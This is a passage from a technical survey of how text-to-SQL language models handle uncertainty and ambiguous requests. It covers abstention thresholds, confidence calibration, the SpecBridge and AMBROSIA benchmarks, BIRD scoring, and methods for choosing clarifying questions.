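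p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−c) = p(1 + c) − c

This is greater than zero when

p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, the threshold is 1/2, so the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. With c = 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, each with an 85% chance of being right. At c = 1, it can expect 85 − 15 = 70 points. At c = 10, it can expect 85 − 10 × 15 = −65 points, so it should not have answered. For an irreversible change to the data, c would be even higher.

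In *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, Song, Ward and colleagues (2026) applied this formula, known as Chow's rule, to EHRSQL questions about intensive-care patients. They note that the exact threshold is slightly higher if the question may be unanswerable, since declining might then earn a point. They left the agent that wrote the SQL unchanged and trained small separate models to estimate p from its reasoning, queries and results.

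With c = 1, this filter cut the share of questions that GPT-4o answered from 84% to 55% and raised the accuracy of those answers from 54% to 69%. With c = 9, the estimate met the 90% threshold on only three of 2,101 questions, so the filtered system declined almost everything. It scored 0.03 per question, compared with −3.02 for the unfiltered agent. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models make fewer mistakes, but Song and colleagues warn that a better agent may also be harder to monitor. GPT-4o's failures resembled its successes more closely than some weaker models' failures resembled theirs.

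### Estimating the probability

Chow's rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers assigned a 90% chance of being right are right. Raw confidence scores usually are not calibrated. When Song and colleagues applied their filter to the smaller GPT-4o-mini, its uncorrected scores were above 0.9 for 44% of the answers, but only 71% of those answers were right. They had to correct the scores against past results before using them.

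*What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) compared several sources of confidence on 800 difficult questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries for each question, and Richardson scored the most common one. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct query gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Source of confidence | AUROC |
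|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.50 |
| The model's own probability for the query | 0.67 |
| Agreement among the eight attempts | 0.675 |
| A language model's verdict on the query | 0.72 to 0.78 |
| The verdicts of two companies' models combined | 0.82 |

As the top row shows, getting a result is not a reliable sign of success. Agreement is also a weak signal because a model can make the same mistake eight times, which happened most often on the simpler questions. Asking the model to review its own work did not help either. After one round of revision, GPT-4o-mini gave 99% of its queries a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 47% of them were right.

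Even the best combination left many questions unanswered. In one test it answered 27% of them and got 24% of those answers wrong. Training can improve such figures, but *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that models trained to abstain look better largely because they have become better at answering rather than at abstaining. A penalty score like TrustSQL's rises with either improvement, so it doesn't show which one occurred.

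Statistical guarantees are also possible. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) measures errors on questions with known answers, then sets a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the error rate among accepted answers below a chosen limit. This guarantee covers only the overall rate, whereas PRECISE's theorem applies to each tractable question. A hospital's system could therefore meet a 5% limit overall and still misread the same kind of question every time.

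### Sure of the wrong interpretation

All these estimates of p share a weakness when a request is ambiguous. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026), in *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, give an example from their work at the drug company Bayer: "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" This could mean age now or age at diagnosis.

Suppose the two meanings are equally likely and give different counts. A model settles on current age and writes a query that has a 98% chance of counting current adults correctly. It writes the same query eight times out of eight, and a second model, which also reads "over 18" as current age, approves it. But the chance that the user gets the right number is:

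P(right) = P(user meant current age) × P(query is right for current age) = 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49

The apparent confidence of 98% is above the threshold even for c = 10, but the true figure of 49% is below the threshold for c = 1. At c = 10, the expected score for answering is 0.49 − 5.1 = −4.61.

Calibration does not necessarily fix this. Developers calibrate against collections that usually give one reference query per question, so the calibrated confidence is the chance of agreeing with whoever wrote that query. If the annotator also assumed current age, the model's answer counts as correct every time.

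In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues measured the problem on general-knowledge questions. They took 539 clear questions and made an ambiguous version of each by removing details, so that the right response was to ask for clarification. Then they tested 16 ways of measuring confidence on five models. Their score is 1 when a method ranks the responses perfectly from best to worst and 0 when it does no better than chance. All 16 methods did worse once the ambiguous questions were mixed in. The method that did best on the clear questions alone fell from 0.644 to 0.427 on the mixture, where the highest score for any method was 0.453.

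### Measuring the interpretations instead

One solution is to check how many meanings a request has before judging the answer. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi have a model list possible interpretations, then write several queries for each. Their method scores how much the interpretations differ and, separately, how much the answers vary within a single interpretation. If the interpretations differ, the system should ask the user what they meant. If the answers vary within a single interpretation, the request was clear but the model is unreliable, so a person should review the query instead. In their results, the quarter of queries that scored high on both contained 51% of the errors.

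Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, go further and leave the answers out. A model writes several clarified versions of the request, groups those that mean the same thing, and can also estimate how likely each meaning is. The uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities:

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

Here p(i) is the probability of interpretation i. Two equally likely meanings of "over 18" give an entropy of 1 bit. If the current-age meaning had a probability of 95%, the entropy would be about 0.29 bits, and with only one possible meaning it would be zero.

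Nahum and colleagues argue that answers can distort this measurement in either direction. A model might use current age in its query even when the clarified request specifies age at diagnosis. The answers would then agree, and the ambiguity would go undetected. Or the model might count patients in one query and diagnoses in another, although both requests meant the same thing, and the different answers would falsely suggest ambiguity.

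They compared the approaches on three collections of questions, using the same clarified requests for each. The AUROC for telling ambiguous requests from clear ones averaged 63.34 out of 100 without answers, compared with 60.85 for the best method that used them. The gap was widest on AMBROSIA, a text-to-SQL collection, where it averaged 5.02 points. Leaving out the answers also cut the text the models had to generate by a factor of 4 to 26. Still, a score of 63 means that, given one ambiguous request and one clear one, the method would pick the wrong one as ambiguous more than a third of the time. A system that relied on this method alone would often ask needless questions and miss necessary ones.

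*Probing Ambiguity* (2026) compares query results, as PleaSQLarify does, and treats a request as ambiguous only if they differ. If every dermatitis patient in the database is over 18 now and was over 18 at diagnosis, both readings return the same count, so the system doesn't need to ask which was meant. This is sensible for a single lookup but risky for a query that somebody saves and runs every month, because the counts will differ as soon as the hospital adds a 30-year-old who was diagnosed at 10. Nahum and colleagues would count the request as ambiguous even while the counts match.

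Both methods depend on the model to generate the interpretations. PRECISE could prove that it had found every reading its lexicon allowed, but a language model can't prove that its list is complete. If the model doesn't generate age at diagnosis as a reading, the entropy is zero, there is no second query to run, and the request looks clear.

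## SpecBridge: language models that choose without saying so

A shop rents out two films at $6 each, one for two days and the other for six. The manager wants to know the average rental price per day. The first film costs $3 a day and the second $1, so the average daily price is $2.00. But the average price is $6 and the average rental lasts four days, which gives $1.50. Both calculations fit the manager's words, and both are simple in SQL:

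```
A: AVG(price / days)
B: AVG(price) / AVG(days)
```

Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, tested four language models with this request for the average rental price per day of films with each age rating. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four used calculation A. Sonnet and Luna mentioned that the request left a choice open, but only Sonnet also supplied B. In the database they queried, films rated G cost more per day than films rated PG or R under A, but less than both under B.

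Such choices can change published findings. Xu and colleagues cite an influential study which reported that high public debt slows economic growth. It averaged growth within each country before averaging across countries, so a single year of data from New Zealand counted as much as decades from another country. With corrected data and every year weighted equally, growth in high-debt countries came out at 2.2% a year instead of −0.1%. (The corrections to the data account for some of that difference.)

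A model may leave out an interpretation because it cannot compute that interpretation, or because it stops after giving one answer. Xu and colleagues built a test called SpecBridge to tell these two failures apart.

### Three requests that differ in one choice

SpecBridge consists of sets of three requests to the same database. In the film set, the requests share all their wording except one phrase:

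| Request | Correct response | Phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Open request | Both, or one with the choice mentioned | "average rental price per day" |
| Specific request for A | Only A | "the average of each film's daily price" |
| Specific request for B | Only B | "average price divided by average duration" |

Xu and colleagues gave each model the same instructions every time, which were to state any important assumption that the request did not settle and to add SQL for any other interpretation the request supported. They scored the SQL by running it and comparing the results with those of reference queries. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged whether the explanation mentioned the choice.

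If a model gets a specific request wrong, it cannot compute that interpretation. If it answers both specific requests correctly but gives only one of those answers to the open request, it has failed to report an interpretation it could compute. If it raises the choice when the request already specifies an interpretation, it has given a false alarm. A stronger model might fix the first failure, but the second needs only a change in what the model reports.

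To find realistic choices, the researchers looked at questions that models got wrong in Spider and in BIRD, a newer collection with larger databases. A program described each reference query in exact words, including every join, filter and rule for ties. When a model failed on the original question but succeeded with the exact description, the original wording had caused the failure. Sometimes this was because the question left open which calculation to use.

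The researchers then generated new queries on 12 existing databases and had Opus change one such choice in each and write the three requests. Automatic checks passed 307 sets. Two of the researchers reviewed these without seeing how the models had done, and kept the 232 in which a reasonable analyst could mean either interpretation. Finally, they dropped types of choice on which the reference queries in BIRD and Spider almost always agree. That left 204 sets, of which all but one belong to five types:

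| Choice | Sets | Example of an open request | The two interpretations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of averaging | 61 | Average rental price per day | Mean of the films' daily prices, or average price over average duration |
| What to count | 47 | Number of attendees at events with a given status | 297 attendance records, or 30 different people |
| Cutoffs | 42 | Average of the higher-value invoices, using 3.98 as the cutoff | Include invoices of exactly 3.98, or leave them out |
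| Missing values | 29 | Each major's share of a club's members | Count members with no major in the total, or leave them out |
| Ties | 24 | Top 10 telescopes by share of detected signals | 10 telescopes, or 51 including all those tied with the tenth |

### Models that can compute both answers but give one

The models answered between 80% and 98% of the specific requests correctly, so they could usually compute each interpretation, but they reported far fewer interpretations when the request was open. The middle column below gives the share of open requests for which a model returned both answers, counting only sets where it had answered both specific requests correctly. The last column gives the same figure for the 43 sets where the choice is in a filter, which is nearly always a cutoff.

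| Model | Both answers, all sets | Both answers, filter sets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58% | 36 of 41 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48% | 32 of 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 33 of 42 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15% | 14 of 38 |

When a model missed an interpretation of an open request, it could compute that interpretation correctly on its own in 72% to 94% of cases, so most misses were failures to report the interpretation.

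A model can also mention the choice without giving the second answer. The four models mentioned the choice in 38% to 70% of the sets. When a model mentioned it and could compute both interpretations, it still gave only one answer in 10% of cases for the best model and 65% for Luna. The user is then warned but has to ask again. The most common outcome for Haiku and Luna was worse, because they gave one answer without mentioning a choice, even though they could have computed the second.

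The models rarely raised false alarms on the specific requests. None offered the other interpretation as an alternative, and each described the settled choice as open in at most one of 204 responses. This is good evidence that Sonnet can tell an open choice from a settled one, since it also reported so many of the open ones. It is weaker evidence for Luna, which rarely reported any choice and so was unlikely to raise false alarms anyway.

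The models had the most trouble with ties. Sonnet returned both answers in 68% of the sets about averaging and 43% of those about what to count, but in only one of the 22 sets about ties, and no other model did better. Nothing in a request for the top 10 draws attention to possible ties, and the SQL query for it usually ends in `LIMIT 10`, which returns ten rows even if forty more have the same value as the tenth.

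Cutoffs were much easier, probably because the wording of the requests made the ambiguity easy to notice. Forty of the 42 gave a value "as the cutoff" or "threshold" without saying whether to include it. Without these sets, the overall figures would be lower.

Asking a model several times usually did not produce both interpretations. On 55 of the sets, the researchers asked each model five times for SQL alone, and no model gave both interpretations in more than 14 sets. Sonnet gave both in 34 sets with a single response when told to explain and offer alternatives. This is one more reason to distrust agreement among several attempts as a sign that a system has understood the user.

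Users also couldn't learn to predict which interpretation a model will pick. In the sets about ties and counting, when a model's main answer matched one of the two interpretations, 76% to 91% of the time it matched the one usual in BIRD and Spider, which also has the simpler SQL. But on BIRD's own questions about ties and counting, the models' answers matched the reference query 37 times and the other interpretation 90 times.

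Each set counts only two interpretations, so a model is not penalized for missing a third. Each set also tests only one choice, although a real request may leave several open. A model wrote the requests, and some are stiffer than what an analyst would type. To check whether this mattered, Xu and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol rewrite the open requests in 60 sets, and no model's rate of returning both answers changed significantly. The human review also made little difference. Without it, the models' rates of returning both answers would have ranged from 11% to 48% instead of 15% to 58%.

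The test also gave the models more help than most users would by asking for assumptions and alternatives, so models may report fewer choices in ordinary use. It doesn't measure how often real requests leave this kind of choice open, or how often the person asking would care. The reviewers asked whether an analyst could mean either interpretation, but an analyst might mean one of them only one time in fifty.

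### What BIRD and Spider scores measure

Developers usually compare text-to-SQL systems by their scores on Spider and BIRD. Spider tests whether a system can handle databases it has not seen. BIRD adds larger databases and short notes of outside knowledge, such as which codes in a medical table count as abnormal. Both benchmarks pair each question with one reference query. The scoring program runs the system's query and the reference query, and counts the answer as right if the results match.

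This works if the question has one meaning. One BIRD question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a partner whose bank is AB. The reference query joins accounts to transactions and counts the rows, which gives 2,260. Counting each account once gives 55. Most people asking this question would probably want 55, but a system that returned it would be marked wrong.

To see how common this is, Xu and colleagues took 664 BIRD development questions that left such a choice open and switched the reference query to the other interpretation. The answer changed for 156 of them, about a tenth of all BIRD development questions. They gave 137 questions of this sort to the four models, and two of the researchers confirmed that both interpretations were valid for 79 of the 137.

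On those 79 questions, the models' combined accuracy was 25% by BIRD's scoring and 57% when either interpretation counted as correct. On 17 of the questions, all four models gave the answer that BIRD marks wrong. One was "Who is the tallest superhero?", for which BIRD's reference query returns one hero although two are tied. Another was how many patients with a certain diagnosis had a normal protein level, for which the reference query counts 780 laboratory records instead of the 37 patients they belong to.

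The jump from 25% to 57% applies only to questions the researchers selected because the choice matters. It amounts to about 25 more right answers per model. Across BIRD's roughly 1,500 development questions, this would raise a score by less than two percentage points. That could reorder two systems with similar scores, but it would not make a poor system good. Some of the 79 questions may also reflect mistakes in the reference query rather than genuine choices, as the North Bohemia question seems to.

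The greater problem is that a system gains a point for correctly guessing which interpretation the question's author had in mind, but nothing for pointing out that two heroes are tied. Authors' habits also differed. When a question asks for the highest or lowest of something, the reference queries written by BIRD's and Spider's own authors return a single row more than 90% of the time. In two older sets of questions that Spider absorbed, about geography and restaurants, only 21 of 247 such queries do. A system that has learned one habit will lose points on questions that follow the other.

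Wording also matters beyond these choices. On 100 BIRD questions held back for testing, the four models answered 49% to 74% correctly from the original question and 96% to 100% from an exact description of the reference query. They could nearly always write the SQL when told exactly what the author wanted. But the exact description also states which columns to show and which steps to take, so only part of this gap comes from ambiguity.

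A model can also make a choice without saying so and still return the correct result. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that agents that could question the user often reached the reference answer without checking every assumption it depended on.

### Earlier collections of ambiguous questions

Two earlier collections do give credit for more than one interpretation. *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first, AmbiQT. They edited Spider's databases so that more than 3,000 questions each had two correct queries. For most, they replaced a column or table with two that had similar names, such as "singer" and "performer". For 288, they split a table, so that a system might or might not need a join. For 101, they added stored totals or averages, so that a system could look a figure up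 or calculate it.

They tested whether both correct queries appeared among a system's top five. The version of ChatGPT available then passed for 9% to 37% of questions, depending on the type of ambiguity. Its five outputs were often trivial variations on one query. Asked for students' names and numbers of friends, when the database had both a full name and a given name, one model used the given name three times with different grouping and then invented two columns. Bhaskar and colleagues raised the range to between 25% and 59% by making a system first vary the structure of the query, such as the number of joins, and then fill in the names of tables and columns.

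In *AMBROSIA* (2024), Saparina and Lapata objected that editing Spider in this way produces unrealistic databases with duplicate information. They generated 846 new databases and paid people to write ambiguous questions about them, along with an unambiguous rewording for each meaning. The 1,277 ambiguous questions cover the ambiguities of scope and attachment that caused problems for early interfaces, as well as vague words. For example, the answer to "Who issued CD Special?" could be a bank, a branch or both.

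Llama 3 70B did best of the models from 2024, but it found every interpretation for only 1.9% of the ambiguous questions. GPT-4o did so for 0.4%. The models also strongly favored some interpretations over others. For example, a request for "the writers and editors on a work-for-hire" could mean that only the editors have that kind of contract, or that the writers do too. When Llama 3 70B found a correct interpretation of a question like this, 98% of the time it was the one that applies the condition to both groups.

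AmbiQT tests ambiguity in the schema and AMBROSIA tests ambiguity in the wording, but neither covers choices about how to calculate a figure. AMBROSIA's definition of ambiguity explicitly excludes the treatment of missing values. Their scores also count when a system leaves out an interpretation, but don't show whether the system could have computed it.

AMBROSIA's data do allow that check, because each ambiguous question comes with its clear versions. Xu and colleagues ran it with their four models on 120 of the questions. The models could compute 49% to 66% of the interpretations they had missed, compared with 72% to 94% on SpecBridge, so inability explains more of the misses on AMBROSIA. But even when a model answered every clear version correctly, it returned all the interpretations of the ambiguous question only 12% to 28% of the time.

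### Listing the interpretations first

One remedy is to spell out the possible meanings in words before writing any SQL. *Disambiguate First Parse Later* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) gives the example "return the rating of each hotel", where "rating" could mean the number of stars, a guest score or both. One model lists possible meanings. A second, trained on incomplete lists, adds any that seem to be missing. A third writes a query for each meaning.

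The second model raised the share of AmbiQT questions with both queries from 26.0% to 53.2%. On AMBROSIA, which it had not trained on, the share rose only from 16.9% to 18.8%, partly because the third model had trouble writing the SQL. Even when given AMBROSIA's human-written interpretations, the third model produced every correct query for only 49% of the questions. Newer models write SQL far more reliably, so failures to report now stand out.

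The method can add interpretations but never removes any. Saparina and Lapata thought this acceptable because users could ignore the irrelevant ones. That is reasonable for one irrelevant query but less so for several. In a later test on 131 AMBROSIA questions, only 26% of the method's queries were correct.

The same two researchers then tried training a single model to do the whole job. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, used reinforcement learning with two different rewards:

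```
ambiguous request: reward = correct answers found / correct answers that exist
clear request:     reward = correct answers given / all answers given
```

A model that finds only one of a request's two correct answers scores 1/2, so finding the other would raise its score. Adding wrong answers lowers the score, so a model that gives the one correct answer to a clear request plus two wrong ones scores 1/3. The training data need several correct answers for each ambiguous question but no written interpretations.

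The trained model, IntentRL, has 4 billion parameters. It returned every interpretation for 74.1% of AMBROSIA's ambiguous test questions, while a 235-billion-parameter model that had instructions but no such training did so for 18.3%. IntentRL's rate on AmbiQT was 49.1% without further training. Evidently, even a small model can be trained to report more than one interpretation.

*Probing Ambiguity* (October 2026) uses a method called adversarial intent resolution, which needs no training. The program first asks a language model for the most likely interpretation of the request. In a second call, it asks for a different interpretation that the wording still supports. It repeats this, ruling out every interpretation so far, until the model finds no more or there are five. The program then runs a query for each and discards any whose results match another's. For "Show $150 wellness programs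 and day spas", it found two results if the price applies to both and six if it applies only to the wellness programs. It showed the user both interpretations with their results and asked which was meant.

Neither method was always better. When the models could see all the data in AMBROSIA's databases, IntentRL scored higher on a measure that combines completeness with precision (0.786 against 0.729). When they could see only the schema, as a company with confidential data might require, the adversarial method scored higher (0.679 against 0.618). The adversarial method also produced fewer unwanted answers, though it took about 40 seconds per question. With all the data visible, it gave more results than there were correct answers for 33% of questions, compared with 76% for IntentRL.

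The adversarial method still missed some ambiguities. When asked what experience the best-paid open position required, it returned the minimum number of years and overlooked a second column for the preferred number. In another case the fault may lie with AMBROSIA, which made a silent choice of its own. The request was for lobbies or terraces that "can accommodate 500 people", but the reference query looks for a size of exactly 500. The adversarial method looked for 500 or more, as most event planners would, and lost credit.

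### Deciding first, then answering

Xu and colleagues' own remedy relies on two of their findings, that current models can usually compute an interpretation when asked for it alone, and that they seldom see a choice where there is none. They call it Decide-then-answer:

1. One call to the model lists the interpretations of the request, writing each out as a complete request.
2. If there is only one, another call answers it. If there are several, the model answers up to four, each in a separate call.
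3. The program runs all the queries, drops any that fail, and shows identical results only once.
4. The user sees the first answer, with the others as alternatives.

For the shop manager, the reply would give the figures from calculation A, explain that the request did not specify how to average the daily price, and add the figures from B.

The researchers compared this with three other methods, using Sonnet and Sol. The table counts the requests for which each method returned every interpretation.

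| Method | SpecBridge, of 111 (Sonnet / Sol) | AMBROSIA, of 90 (Sonnet / Sol) |
|---|---|---|
| Give one answer and state its interpretation | 0 / 0 | 9 / 8 |
| Ask for every interpretation in one call | 64 / 47 | 26 / 18 |
| Disambiguate, then parse | 10 / 35 | 30 / 54 |
| Decide, then answer | 78 / 62 | 32 / 37 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the gain over a single answer, which is 63 percentage points on SpecBridge and 29 on AMBROSIA. They chose that baseline because commercial assistants typically return one interpretation. But a single answer cannot contain two interpretations, so it always scores zero on SpecBridge. A more informative baseline is one call that asks for every interpretation. Compared with that, the method gains about 13 points on SpecBridge for each model, and on AMBROSIA it gains 7 points for Sonnet and 21 for Sol. It still left out at least one interpretation for more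 than half of the ambiguous questions in AMBROSIA.

Its main strength is that it covers more interpretations without adding unnecessary ones to its replies to clear requests. It found nothing to disambiguate in 86% to 90% of SpecBridge's specific requests. Pooled over both models, its precision on clear requests was about the same as that of a single answer. With Sol, disambiguate-then-parse found more interpretations on AMBROSIA, but fewer than half of its answers to the clear questions there were right. It did badly on SpecBridge because it restated each interpretation as a short question, which lost other details of the request.

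### Answering both ways or asking

Returning two answers spares the user from replying to a clarifying question. To measure how many user turns this saves, the researchers simulated a user who had one interpretation in mind and stated it in a second turn if the first response did not include the matching answer. They assumed that one in five AMBROSIA questions was ambiguous. For every 100 requests, Decide-then-answer needed 35 fewer user turns than a system that asked a clarifying question whenever it found a choice, and about 15 fewer than a system that gave a single answer. It also finished with the right answer more often than either, because when its first response included that answer, it did not have to make a second attempt, which could fail.

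Asking took 35 more turns, partly because the assistant asked too often. Only 20 of the 100 requests were ambiguous, so at least 15 of the extra turns must have come from questions about clear requests. An assistant that better judged when to ask would close some of the gap.

The simulated user also recognised the right interpretation every time, whereas the studies of NaLIR and PleaSQLarify found that real people sometimes miss it. Counting turns also leaves out the time spent reading a second table of results. Xu and colleagues have not yet studied how analysts react when a system reports a choice. They rebuilt the behaviour of commercial assistants from documentation instead of testing the products.

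Even so, answering both ways makes sense when there are two short answers and running the query doesn't change the data. It would not have worked for PIQUE, which could not both move Brown to Marketing and put Baker in charge of Sales.

Once the user has picked an interpretation, the system has to combine that choice with the original request. Several systems do this by having a model rewrite the whole request as a new question. Xu and colleagues compared this with leaving the request alone and adding one clause, such as "Divide the average price by the average duration." On 363 interpretations, the added clause led to the right answer 80.7% of the time, and two ways of rewriting did 8.5 and 10.5 percentage points worse. When a rewrite turned a right answer into a wrong one, it had lost the user's choice only 12% of the time. More often it had lost a formula, column or join from the original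 request. A user who checked the rewrite for their choice would usually find it, and might not notice what was missing.

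## BIRD-Interact: deciding when and what to ask

Giving the user every answer becomes impractical when a request leaves several choices open. The program then has to ask, as Codd wanted Rendezvous to do, and decide which questions are worth the user's time.

Many conversational test sets can't show how well a model decides when and what to ask, because the conversations are already written. PRACTIQ, for example, pairs ambiguous and unanswerable questions with clarifications. Huo, Xu and colleagues (2025) object that fixed transcripts give every model the same conversation, whatever it would have asked. Their benchmark, *BIRD-INTERACT*, has a simulated user who replies to the model's own questions. It contains 600 tasks, plus a set of 300 on simpler databases. In about a third of the tasks, the user wants to change or manage the data rather than only read it.

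### Tasks with missing information

The researchers began with clear requests and had 12 annotators remove information. Sometimes they removed it from the user's words, leaving "elderly people" without an age or a figure without the number of decimal places, and sometimes from the documentation that the model can consult. In one task, the user asks about "urgent care". The documentation defines this through a measure called AVS, which depends on two other measures. Because the annotators removed the entry for AVS, the model can't get from the phrase to the formula without asking.

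A task in the full set has about four such gaps on average. If the model answers correctly, the user makes a second request that builds on the first and may need a table that the first request created.

The simulated user is a language model that has the correct SQL, so it might give the answer away. When asked for things they should have refused, such as the correct query, simulators of the usual design replied improperly up to 67.4% of the time. Huo and colleagues' simulator first classifies each question as about a planned gap, about some other reasonable detail, or improper. It then uses the relevant fragment of the correct query to answer reasonable questions and declines improper ones. This cut the failure rate to as low as 2.7%.

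Real users run out of patience, so the benchmark limits the conversation. It does this differently in its two modes. In the conversational mode, the model follows a fixed sequence of asking, answering and making one correction if its query fails. The limit is:

questions allowed = number of gaps + patience

With the standard patience of 3, a model can ask seven questions about a task with four gaps. In the agentic mode, the model chooses freely among nine actions, such as reading documentation, running a trial query, asking the user or submitting an answer. Each action has a price, and the model can spend:

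budget = 6 + 2 × number of gaps + 2 × patience

That gives 20 units for the same task. Questions to the user and submissions cost the most.

The first models did badly in both modes. These are the results for the two strongest on the full set:

| Model | Mode | First request solved | Both requests solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Conversational | 25.0% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5 | Conversational | 14.5% | 8.7% |
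| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agentic | 20.3% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5 | Agentic | 29.2% | 17.0% |

Of seven models, GPT-5 did best as an agent but worst on the first request in conversation. To find out why, Huo and colleagues gave it the clarification dialogues that two other models, Qwen-3-Coder and o3-mini, had held about the same tasks. GPT-5 then solved significantly more of the tasks, so it could write the SQL but had not obtained the information it needed in its own dialogues.

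As agents, the models were also poor at choosing where to look for information. Asking the user and submitting an answer made up 61% of their actions, although each used more of the budget than any other kind of action, and the models rarely checked the documentation first.

### Stopping too early

More recently, in *Beyond Correctness*, Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, a model from May 2026. It solved 74.3% of their tasks from the smaller set and 67.1% of those from the full set. These figures are not comparable with GPT-5's because the researchers kept only tasks that Opus could solve when given every clarification in advance, which left 171 of the 300 and 225 of the 600. They also ignored gaps about details such as decimal places.

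Opus solved only 22.8% of the 171 tasks without asking any questions, so questions clearly helped. But it typically asked 2.3 questions about a task with 3.6 gaps, and often still got the right answer by guessing what it had not asked. The table separates these cases for Opus working freely and for Opus with PlanPool, a method that Li and colleagues designed to make it ask more of its questions. The last row follows from the figures they report.

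| Outcome | 171 tasks, free | 171 tasks, PlanPool | 225 tasks, free | 225 tasks, PlanPool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, asked about every gap | 33.9% | 49.1% | 31.6% | 48.0% |
| Right, missed a gap | 40.4% | 32.2% | 35.6% | 19.1% |
| Wrong, missed a gap | 17.0% | 8.2% | 19.1% | 8.4% |
| Wrong, asked about every gap | 8.7% | 10.5% | 13.8% | 24.5% |

Asking more questions raised accuracy. Opus solved 64.9% of the 171 tasks when told to ask two questions about each, and 88.9% when told to ask ten. But the extra questions were increasingly unhelpful. Of the roughly 9.5 questions it asked per task at the highest setting, 2.9 concerned details that didn't matter and 1.8 had no answer that the user could give. The other 4.8 addressed real gaps, but a task had only 3.6 gaps on average, so some of these questions must have asked about the same gap.

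Li and colleagues then told Opus to list its questions before asking any. It planned 4.1 questions on average and asked 3.3. After a few replies, or after finding something relevant in the database, it wrote the SQL with questions still on the list. Giving Opus all the information about the database at the start led it to ask even fewer questions and solve fewer tasks.

PlanPool keeps the list of questions outside the model's own text. The model can add or delete questions, but it cannot submit SQL until it has asked or deleted every one. This halved the share of tasks in which Opus missed a gap and got the answer wrong, but overall accuracy on the 225 tasks stayed at 67.1%. In nearly a quarter of the tasks, Opus asked about every gap and still failed, though it had solved all of these tasks when given the clarifications in advance. Either the replies it got were less useful than the prepared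 clarifications, or it did not apply them properly.

### The most informative question

Suppose a manager asks, "How many new customers did we get last year?" "Last year" could mean the calendar year or the financial year, and "new" could refer to opening an account or making a first purchase. A model writes four candidate queries and estimates how likely each is to be the one the manager wants:

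| Query | Year | "New" means | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Calendar | Opened an account | 0.4 |
| B | Financial | Opened an account | 0.3 |
| C | Financial | First purchase | 0.2 |
| D | Calendar | First purchase | 0.1 |

The entropy of these probabilities, the measure of uncertainty that Nahum and colleagues used, is about 1.85 bits. A good question leaves as little of this uncertainty as possible. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the reply:

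gain = H(queries) − Σ P(reply) × H(queries, given that reply)

The manager is equally likely to answer "calendar" or "financial" to the question "Calendar year or financial year?" If the answer is "calendar", A and D remain, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and an entropy of 0.72 bits. If it is "financial", B and C remain, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and an entropy of 0.97 bits. The average entropy after the answer is 0.85 bits, so the gain is 1.85 − 0.85 = 1 bit, the most that any question with two possible answers can yield.

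The question "Do you mean customers who made their first purchase in the calendar year?" has only a 10% chance of a "yes", which would identify the right query. A "no" would leave three queries, with 1.53 bits of uncertainty between them. The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.9 × 1.53 = 1.38 bits, so the gain is about 0.47 bits. The question about what "new" means falls in between, with a gain of 0.88 bits.

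Earlier systems had simpler rules for choosing questions. MISP, from 2019, asked about uncertain steps in a query, and other systems always settled the columns before the conditions. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses the measure above. A language model writes several SQL queries with probabilities. The program compares the queries piece by piece to find where they differ, and calculates the expected gain from asking about each difference. It asks about the one with the highest gain, discards the queries that don't fit the reply, rescales the remaining probabilities and starts again. It stops when one query passes a set level of confidence or no differences remain.

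The researchers tested the rule on 290 Spider questions for which the model's most probable query had a probability below 0.7. The system returned the right result for 76.6% of them, compared with 73.4% for a version that calculated the gain as if all replies were equally likely and 70.1% for one that chose its clarifying questions at random. The difference between the top two is about nine of the 290 questions. The paper's tables compare accuracy but do not give the number of clarifying questions asked, although the main reason to choose them carefully is to ask fewer.

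On AmbiQT, where each question has two correct queries, the system also beat models that could not ask questions, by about 11 percentage points or more when the ambiguity was in a column or table name. This comparison is weak because those models could not tell which of the two queries was the expected answer. Adding the method to four existing systems raised each one's accuracy by about three points on Spider 2.0, a much harder benchmark. The best one rose from 24.9% to 27.9%, so most of its failures had some other cause.

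The formula also uses the model's probabilities without checking them, and any query the model never wrote has a probability of zero. It treats two queries as different even if they return the same number, in which case asking the manager to choose would be pointless.

### Asking after the answer, before it, or after a trial run

Sphinteract (Zhao, Deep and colleagues, 2024) shows the user a query with its result and asks for clarification only if the user rejects the answer. A language model then summarises what it has learned so far, checks for four kinds of ambiguity, and asks one multiple-choice question with room for a free reply. In one example, the user asks "Where is the first 'BWR' type power plant built and located?" Sphinteract first asks whether "located" calls for a country or coordinates. It then asks whether "first" means the plant where construction began earliest or the one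 that opened earliest.

With GPT-4 Turbo on 208 questions from KaggleDBQA, a collection based on real databases, accuracy rose with each question:

| Questions asked, at most | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29.3% |
| 1 | 53.4% |
| 2 | 64.9% |
| 3 | 70.2% |
| 4 | 71.6% |

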